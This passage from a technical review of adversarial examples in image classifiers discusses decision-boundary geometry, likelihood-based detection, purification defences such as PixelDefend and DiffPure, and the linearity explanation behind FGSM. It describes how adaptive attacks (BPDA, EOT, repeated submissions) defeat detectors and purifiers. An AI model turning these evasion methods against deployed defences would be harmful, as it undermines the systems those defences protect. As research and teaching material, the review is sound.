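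These distances are also consistent with 50 separate pockets, one along each direction, so Paiton and colleagues tested the space between the directions too. They drew 100 random combinations of the first n directions, for increasing n, and searched for the boundary along each. The distances again grew smoothly. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them.

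Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large continuous subspaces, which contradicts the view that adversarial examples are isolated. They describe this as evidence that adversarial examples occupy "dense regions", meaning broad, continuous ones. Szegedy and colleagues meant nearly the opposite by "dense" when they compared the set of adversarial examples to the rational numbers.

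The 50 close directions found for every image also suggest that the boundary bends, so the error region is probably not a half-space. For a linear classifier with ten classes, an exact version of this search would find at most nine directions, ignoring the effect of the pixel limits. Each of the nine wrong classes contributes one flat boundary, and a change parallel to all nine boundaries never reaches any of them. An imprecise search might find more than nine directions, but probably not 50 close ones for every image. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at points for 50 of the images and found that at every point it curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others.

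The boundary curved much more within the subspaces the search found than within random subspaces. This may explain why the flat-boundary formula predicts the effects of noise so well. Random noise moves an image mostly in directions where the boundary is nearly flat, whereas an attack finds the directions where it curves.

### How far the fifty directions reach

Fifty directions are 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 to limit the computation. The search had not failed on any image by then, so 50 is a lower bound on the number of close directions. The distances in the other 3,022 dimensions remain unknown.

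The search is also greedy, fixing each direction before it looks for the next, and it may miss the smallest change at any stage. Both shortcomings make the boundary seem farther away than it is, so they don't weaken the finding that many directions lead to close errors. But the search follows gradients, so it may miss a tiny pocket of errors that doesn't affect the gradient at a distance. The binary search along each random combination can also miss a small pocket close to the image, because it finds only one point where the label changes, and that point may be farther away.

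When measuring between the directions, Paiton and colleagues left out every combination whose boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network. A single flat boundary would also exclude half of the combinations, since half point away from it. Still, the omitted boundaries are likely to be farther away than the included ones, so the subspace may be less uniformly close to the boundary than the reported distances suggest.

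On MNIST the regions look narrower. The first direction reached a boundary within a distance of 2 for about 98% of the digits, but the fourth did so for only about 27% and the tenth for about 5%. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most MNIST pixels are already close to pure black or white, which leaves little room to darken the black ones or lighten the white ones. Paiton and colleagues found that most of the adversarial digits lie in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limit of the valid pixel range. These regions are thin partly because the valid images end there, so they differ from pockets of errors surrounded by correct predictions. Still, the evidence for broad regions is weaker on MNIST, the dataset that Szegedy and colleagues studied most closely.

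The CIFAR-10 networks were two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16, whose ordinary versions gave very similar results. Both used the ELU activation function, which is smoother than the ReLU, so that Paiton and colleagues could calculate curvature. They left ReLU networks, which are made up of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases, to future work. The earlier experiments by Ford and colleagues and by Tabacof and Valle partly fill this gap, since they showed connected error regions in other convolutional networks, including some trained on ImageNet.

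### Rarity without scatter

The claim that adversarial examples are rare holds for random noise about as long as the adversarial perturbation, but fails for much stronger noise. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the adversarial length were enough to find an error for 40% of vulnerable images. Where the claim holds, the number of pixels and the image's small distance from the decision boundary are enough to explain it.

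The scatter claim does not accurately describe the adversarial examples that attacks find on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of these lie in regions that extend in many directions, with edges that are nearly flat in some directions and curved in others. Experiments of this kind cannot rule out additional pockets too small for noise or gradients to detect, but such pockets are not needed to explain why attacks succeed. The density claim remains open, because a region can be broad and still contain almost no natural images.

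## Do adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution, and can they be caught there?

The density claim is that adversarial examples lie where the data distribution puts very little probability. Goodfellow and colleagues kept this claim but rejected the idea that the examples lie in pockets. They compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because the classifiers work well on natural data but turn out to be fake at low-probability points.

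If adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions, a defender could reject improbable inputs, or move them back towards the data before classifying them. Researchers have tried both. How well these defences can work depends on what "low probability" means, and on whether low probability causes the errors or merely accompanies them.

### Density, probability and distance from the manifold

The phrase can refer to three different quantities:

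- The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it.
- The total probability of a region is the chance that a natural image falls anywhere inside it.
- The distance from the data manifold is how far a point lies from the nearest plausible natural image.

In high dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the total probability. Take a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical draw. Yet a draw's distance from the centre is almost always between 53 and 58, because so much more of the volume lies far out. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that an ordinary input should belong to the "typical set", the region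 where draws land, and need not have a high density.

If natural images lie near a manifold with a few dozen dimensions in a space of thousands, almost any change to an image, including harmless random noise, moves it off the manifold. It is therefore unsurprising that adversarial examples lie off it too. To explain the errors, the density claim must also include the assumption that classifiers fail off the manifold because their training data came from elsewhere, a mismatch statisticians call covariate shift.

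### Likelihoods under a generative model

The most direct test of the claim comes from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, on the clean CIFAR-10 training images. It predicts each pixel value from the values before it, in reading order, and multiplies the results:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

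They then attacked a ResNet classifier that had 92% accuracy on clean images, with changes of up to eight brightness levels. The PixelCNN typically gave the adversarial images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. A slight change per pixel value is enough for such a drop. If the 3,072 values become harder to predict by an average of 0.01 bits, the likelihood of the whole image falls by a factor of nearly two billion.

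To turn the likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images with a likelihood no higher than the new image's) / (N + 1)

For clean test images, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-values for adversarial images clearly deviated from this pattern. The test worked best on FGSM and a multi-step version of it, and less well on two attacks that search for the smallest successful change to the image.

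The experiment also included random noise of up to eight brightness levels. This noise moved images outside the training distribution too, but the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under the strongest attack. Low likelihood is therefore not enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some kinds of function over others) that many networks share. That may be right, but then the bias, rather than low likelihood, explains much of why the attacks cause errors.

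It is also unclear whether a generative model's likelihood measures how natural an image is. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that Glow, a generative model, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reports that PixelCNNs can make the same kind of mistake. This is a problem for the density claim because Song and colleagues had compared an adversarial attack to training a classifier on MNIST and testing it on house numbers.

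One cause is that these models tend to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, a clear correlation reported in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection*. An attack usually makes an image more complex by adding fine, irregular detail, so the image's likelihood would probably fall even if it looked just as natural. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training set, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning.

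Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether the likelihoods of a set of inputs are typical of the training data, so that the test also flags likelihoods that are too high. It caught some of the cases that earlier methods had missed.

### Are adversarial changes perpendicular to the manifold?

Other tests use geometry instead of likelihood. One measures local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data spread out around a point, estimated from the distances to the point's nearest neighbours. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (2018) used it to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones, assuming that only the normal images lie on the data manifold.

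*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives a more detailed account. The image manifold is like a sheet of paper floating in a box. Shamir and colleagues propose that the decision boundary lies almost flat against this sheet, rather than cutting through it between the two classes. In their model, the boundary has shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Training can produce such a boundary easily because it only has to push the surface slightly up or down at each image. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image a tiny distance off the sheet.

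The model predicts that adversarial changes are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate a flat approximation of the manifold around each test image. They measured how much of each adversarial change lay along this approximation, and ran a second attack restricted to changes along it.

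The table compares Shamir and colleagues' results with those expected for a random direction. The shares are fractions of squared length, calculated from the average ratios in their paper.

| Dataset | Share of a random change along the manifold | Share of the adversarial change along it | Share of the effect on the scores due to that part | Distance of on-manifold attack relative to ordinary attack |
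|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 5.7 times |

The adversarial changes are close to perpendicular to the manifold, at angles of about 74 to 80 degrees, but random changes are also nearly perpendicular in a space with this many dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial changes aligned more closely with the manifold than random ones would. They pointed away from it more than random changes would, as predicted, only on CIFAR-10, and the difference was small.

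A simple linear response would produce numbers similar to those in the last two columns, so the small effect of the on-manifold part and the much greater distance the on-manifold attack had to go may not be the stronger evidence they appear to be. If the scores changed linearly and the attack followed their gradient, the on-manifold part would contribute to the effect in proportion to its share of the squared length. The on-manifold attack would then have to go 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as far on the three datasets, which is close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. Although the networks are mostly fragile in directions that leave the manifold, nearly all directions do so.

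Synthetic data gave a clearer result. Shamir and colleagues generated points on 128-dimensional manifolds in a 3,072-dimensional space. When the manifold was curved, the adversarial steps were 18 or 33 times as long as their on-manifold part, compared with 4.9 times for a random step. When it was flat, the steps stayed within it almost exactly. So the effect the model predicts can be strong, but it depends on the shape of the data and was much weaker for real images.

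The on-manifold attack also changed the true class of some images. For example, a "7" gained a loop at the top and looked like a "9" to a person. Such images are not adversarial examples, so there may be fewer adversarial examples on the manifold than the attack's successes suggest, which counts in favour of the density claim.

### Confident labels for random noise

Networks perform poorly on inputs far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, which they called "rubbish" inputs. No digit is a correct answer for these, so they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

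A maxout network made errors on 98.35% of noise inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This is partly because the softmax function forces the ten probabilities to add up to one. Giving the network a separate yes-or-no output for each digit let it reject all ten, but it still made errors on 68% of the inputs. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise inputs.

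A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, was the exception and made no errors on the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear models become more confident as inputs move away from the data, whereas an RBF network becomes less so. They concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on a thin manifold around the training data.

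These noise inputs are much more extreme than adversarial examples. About two thirds of their values fall outside the valid pixel range, whereas an adversarial image is almost identical to a real one. The two problems also have different remedies. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on clean digits, but a single gradient-sign step from a noise input still fooled it. Training on random noise therefore did not protect the network against deliberately chosen points nearby, even among rubbish inputs.

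### Errors on the data manifold

Nobody knows the true density or exact manifold of photographs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore designed a dataset where both are known. Its points are spread evenly over each of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to.

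They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned each point to its own sphere after every step, so the point stayed on the data manifold and kept its true class. With this attack, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

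These errors lie on the inner sphere, where every point has the same density, so they are neither off the manifold nor at low-density points. They are improbable only in the sense that the error region has a tiny total probability.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

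Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Even one error in a million gives only 0.21. The limit applies to every possible classifier, however it arranges its errors.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a single cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area must extend to within about 0.10 of the equatorial plane, where nearly all the other points are. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far from other points as this limit allows.

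Avoiding adversarial examples on this dataset is possible, but it requires an error rate of practically zero. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The network classifies every point correctly if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. It learned all 500 correctly with unlimited training data, but got 325 wrong with a million training points. It still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the deviations cancelled out for typical inputs, but an attacker can pick a point where they do not.

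The theorem is weaker for real images. The n in the formula is the dimension of the sphere that holds the data, not the number of pixels in an image. For a sphere in 20 dimensions, which is closer to the estimated dimension of natural images of one class, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance to the nearest error of about half the radius. The theorem also assumes that the data are spread evenly. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. As the resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, so the data lacked the even spread that many of these theorems require, yet adversarial examples still became easier to construct. High dimension therefore matters for photographs,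 but these theorems do not fully explain why.

Stutz and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers, too, have adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold, so Salvatore and colleagues reject the idea that leaving the manifold fully explains adversarial examples.

If classifiers failed on adversarial examples because they had never learned what natural images look like, a classifier that had learned this should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that also classifies digits. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST images, but 97.5% of those that FGSM had changed by 0.25 of the brightness range. This is a single model from before 2015, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that another form of generative training might help, but the result shows that modelling the data distribution does not by itself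 make a classifier robust.

### Classes that extend across nearly every dimension

Salvatore and colleagues approached the question from the classifier's side. For each class, they studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from random noise images and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. To estimate how many dimensions the samples occupied, they used the participation ratio:

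(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally in all directions.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for the natural images of one class. An ImageNet network's classes extended across more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave a similar result, and a prompt of random letters produced as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom".

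A region can be this large and still contain almost no natural images. In the analogy of the sheet of paper floating in a box, all the data lie on the sheet, so the rest of the box has zero probability even though it makes up nearly all the volume. A network can make confident predictions throughout that space without lowering its test accuracy, because no test image falls there.

However, the participation ratio that Salvatore and colleagues measured shows how many directions a class extends in, not how much volume it fills. Images whose values all lie between 0.05 and 0.95 vary in all 3,072 dimensions, yet they occupy only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the space, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The ten classes also cannot each fill most of the space, because no input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once.

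They argue that adversarial examples exist because a region such as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so any image of a dog is close to it. To support this, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the region became harder to reach from random noise. In those most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

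The correlation is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its classes. Robust networks get their robustness mostly from adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away from the training images and might reduce the dimension as a side effect.

The measurement method may also contribute to the correlation. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all dimensions. If a network reaches a probability of 0.9 after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their dimension must be close to 3,072. If a network requires a larger change, the samples can become more alike. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.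 Reducing the dimension directly and then measuring robustness would be a better test of the cause.

### Detecting unlikely inputs

A detector based on the density claim depends on the assumption that adversarial examples are unusual in some way the attacker cannot avoid. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this assumption on ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all ten. Some failed even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner defeated the rest by choosing a loss function for each detector and searching for images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. They concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

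The PixelCNN test was not among the ten, but it has the same weakness in principle. Song and colleagues used attacks that were not designed to keep the likelihood high. They also noted that the test detects changes that make an image less probable more easily than changes that make it more probable.

Song and colleagues argued that such attacks would be difficult because the generative model and the classifier are trained separately, so a change that raises the likelihood should have little in common with one that causes an error. But an attacker does not need a single direction that does both. Paiton and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have at least 50 independent directions that lead to nearby errors, which leaves an attacker a lot of freedom to raise the likelihood as well.

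### Moving inputs back towards the data

Purification defences change every input before classifying it. Song and colleagues' PixelDefend goes through the image in reading order and replaces each value with the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 brightness levels of the original. This approximates a search for the most probable nearby image, since an exact search would take far too long. The method assumes that the purified image has the same true label and that the classifier will label it correctly.

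On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels, PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. With a network adversarially trained using FGSM, PixelDefend reached 69% under the strongest attack.

These attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the two together, but the gradients vanished during backpropagation through the PixelCNN's thousands of steps. The attack took ten hours to produce 100 images, none of which differed from the originals. This is a clear case of gradient masking, though they took it as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find.

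A few months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported an attack that reduced the 46% to 9%. The technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), passes the image through the real purifier before classifying it, but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This works if purification alters the image only slightly. The paper also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

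Other purifiers use different generative models. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes MagNet, which has a detector to reject suspicious inputs and a separate "reformer" to clean the rest, whereas PixelDefend uses one model for both. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a trained image generator can produce. MagNet and Defense-GAN both assume that the generative model captures the data manifold accurately and that the classifier makes no errors on it. The second assumption fails for the concentric spheres. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves, so moving an input back to the correct sphere would not remove them. An adaptive attacker can also look for inputs that the classifier still gets wrong after purification.

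### Diffusion purification

The best-known recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. The added noise is meant to mask the adversarial change so that the model can restore a natural image.

DiffPure is difficult to attack for practical reasons. Computing gradients through all the denoising steps is expensive, and the purifier draws new random noise each time, so a change that works once may fail on the next run. The usual response to the randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs. Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have varied enormously with the attack:

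| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack, in DiffPure's original evaluation | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients and EOT | 46.84% |
| Attack with the purifier's random noise held fixed | 16.8% |

The first and third figures come from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and Liu and Wei (2025) collect the others from earlier work in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does badly here. Simple purifiers such as blurring and JPEG compression return an image close to their input, so BPDA's assumption that they change nothing does little harm. A diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images, so BPDA's gradients are wrong.

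The 16.8% applies to an attacker who knows exactly which random numbers the purifier will use. A real attacker might not, so this figure does not simply replace the 46.84%. But randomness offers less protection if the attacker can try again. For example, if each purification of an image has a 90% chance of defeating the attack, the chance of defeating all 20 of 20 independent attempts is only 12%. *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) criticises evaluations that purify each adversarial image only once, and reports that diffusion purification collapses when the evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

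The computation required still limits evaluations of new diffusion purifiers. *NADD* (2026) tests its method with PGD and EOT, averaging over 20 runs, on a random subset of 512 test images. At that sample size, a measured robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which doesn't account for the possibility that a stronger attack would succeed.

Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification moved adversarial images further from the clean originals, whereas the density claim suggests it should bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average L2 distance from the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. It also made the images less similar to the originals on a measure of perceived structure. As a group, the purified images resembled the clean images more closely in their overall statistics, but this improvement was not consistently related to robustness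 across methods and settings.

Liu and Wei attribute the measured robustness to two other effects. One is the purifier's randomness, which gives attackers poor gradients even when they use EOT. The random noise affected the purifier's output about 170 times as much as small differences in the input did. The other effect is compression. With the noise held fixed, purification shrank a set of images within a radius of 1.00 around the original to a radius of 0.24, removing most of the difference between a clean image and its perturbed copies. Once Liu and Wei had removed the effect of randomness, greater compression went with greater remaining robustness.

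This compression partly supports the density claim. It acts mainly on changes that leave the image manifold, which suggests that some adversarial changes depend on leaving it. Changes along the manifold pass through largely intact, so even a purifier with no randomness to confuse the attacker would leave them for the classifier to handle.

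## The linearity explanation and the fast gradient sign method

The low-probability account describes where adversarial examples lie but does not explain why a trained network mislabels them. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to the networks' nearly linear response to their inputs. They began with a single weighted sum and extended the argument to deep networks. This reasoning also led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack whose success they took as evidence for their explanation.

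### Many small changes to one weighted sum

The argument begins with the premise that a classifier should ignore changes of less than one brightness level per pixel, at least if the classes are well separated. This premise is also the reason for using the L∞ norm.

Now take a classifier that computes a score w·x, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the image by η changes the score by

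w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Under an L∞ budget, each ηᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. The score therefore rises most if every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε, or η = ε sign(w). Each term then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and m is their average size.

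For example, suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 weights, all of size 0.05, and ε is 0.1. Each pixel contributes only 0.005 to the change in the score, but 784 contributions with the same sign add up to 3.92. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The chosen change has 28 times the effect of a typical random one, although every pixel moves by the same amount in both. This factor, √n for n pixels, is also why random noise almost never crosses a nearby flat boundary.

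Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, converts a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 for the correct class gives it a probability of 88%. The random change typically moves that probability by a percentage point or two. The chosen change, applied in the harmful direction, lowers the score to −1.92 and the probability to 13%.

A linear model's score depends only on how well the image lines up with the weights, so a faint pattern that matches them can outweigh much stronger patterns that do not. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture.

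The size of the effect depends on how the weights are distributed. The ratio is 28 only if all the weights are equal in size. It falls to about 22 if they follow a bell curve, and to about 3 if ten are equal and the rest are zero. To change the classification, the shift must also exceed the original score, so a shift of 3.92 would not overturn a score of 10. Tanay and Griffin later objected that the original score may also grow with the number of pixels.

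### How the effect grows with image size

The shift εmn grows in proportion to n if the average weight stays the same. But *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that typical weights get smaller as the number of inputs rises. Developers usually scale a unit's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, so that its output stays in the same range however many inputs it has. The shift then grows in proportion to √n. An ImageNet image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so by this estimate the same ε would shift the score about 14 times as far, rather than 192 times.

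Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this √n growth holds at initialisation for a wide range of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Because training changes the weights, they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Under ordinary training, clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD. Increasing the budget in adversarial training weakened and eventually removed these effects of image size, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

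### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument also requires that they be close enough to linear to have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues based this premise on how people design networks. ReLU and maxout units consist of linear pieces. Designers chose these units, and the LSTM networks used for sequences, partly because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. Sigmoid units flatten out for large positive or negative inputs, but developers tune them to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

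A ReLU network computes a linear function of the image, plus a constant, as long as the same units remain active (output above zero). The function's weights are the gradient of the score at that image, and the calculation for w·η is exact. When a change to the image switches some units on or off, these weights change. The linearity argument therefore depends on the gradient staying roughly the same over a distance of ε, which the design of the units does not guarantee.

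Work on networks with random weights gives the premise mathematical support. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output in a two-layer network of this kind. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that adversarial examples also exist in deeper networks, and attributes this to the networks computing functions that are very close to linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives similar results for other activation functions.

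The theorems concern untrained networks, so they show that a network can be fragile without overfitting or any peculiarity of the training images. However, training could make a network less linear, so the theorems do not establish the linearity premise for trained networks.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

To attack a deep network, we can replace its loss with a straight-line approximation around the original image. Let g = ∇ₓL be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small change η,

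L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η

Maximising g·η is the same problem as maximising w·η. Under an L∞ budget, the solution is η = ε sign(g), the FGSM perturbation, and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the solution is η = εg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

FGSM needs only one gradient, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 computes many for each image.

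For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly, at any ε. If s is the score for the correct class, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises whenever s falls. The largest possible fall in s is ε‖w‖₁, and FGSM achieves it, so the loss after the attack is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

FGSM can work even when the loss is not linear. In the earlier example, where s = 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 3.92, the attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06. The straight-line approximation predicts a rise of only 0.47, about a quarter of the actual rise. FGSM still chooses the best direction because each entry of the gradient keeps the same sign throughout the step.

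With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be exact, even for a linear softmax classifier. The gradient mixes the weights of all the wrong classes according to their current probabilities, but the change that most favours a "7" may differ from the one that most favours a "9". To be certain on MNIST, an attacker would have to try nine directions, one for each wrong digit. In a deep network, the scores are also nonlinear, which adds further error.

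### The 2014 attacks

The table gives Goodfellow and colleagues' main results for FGSM. The last column is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers, where they reported it.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
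| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression result shows most directly that a linear model can fail badly. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the unaltered digits to 99% on digits altered with FGSM. Since FGSM is exact for this model, the weighted sum is enough to explain the rise.

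The maxout network's lower error rate does not mean that it was more robust than the softmax classifier, because FGSM probably missed more of the maxout network's adversarial examples. FGSM is close to optimal for a linear classifier but only approximate for a maxout network. Researchers later found equally severe failures in other deep networks. For example, a convolutional MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained without a defence fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

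The budgets in the table are also much larger than the precision of an image file. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, so the argument from limited precision does not apply. The expectation that the label stays the same depends instead on people still being able to read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to interpret because Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget is a fifth of that standard deviation and is not comparable with the 8/255 that later became standard for unprocessed images.

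Their best-known example does fit the precision argument. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. This ε corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to alter the published 8-bit image. The example shows that such a small step can succeed, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it does on ImageNet.

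Goodfellow and colleagues also found adversarial examples reliably by rotating the input through a small angle towards the gradient, so the attack does not depend on the exact form of the sign method. The success of both methods shows that the gradient at the original image still gives a useful direction at a distance of ε. A linear network would have this property, but so could many nonlinear ones, so the success of FGSM alone cannot establish that linearity is the only cause, or even the main one.

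### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A more direct test is to measure how the class scores change between an image and its adversarial example. In the sweep over ε described earlier, a maxout network's scores for one MNIST digit followed nearly straight lines. Goodfellow published a similar plot for a picture of a car and noted that the scores were linear far from the data.

Scores that vary linearly far from the data are weak evidence for the linearity explanation. A network made entirely of ReLU or maxout units computes a function with a finite number of linear pieces, so along any line the scores are exactly linear beyond some point. Adversarial examples lie close to the original input, so the relevant test is how much the gradient changes within the perturbation budget.

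In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM example in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The line crossed many pieces, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the network were strictly linear around the image, both ends would lie on the same piece, so they concluded that the result falsified the basic assumption of the linearity explanation.

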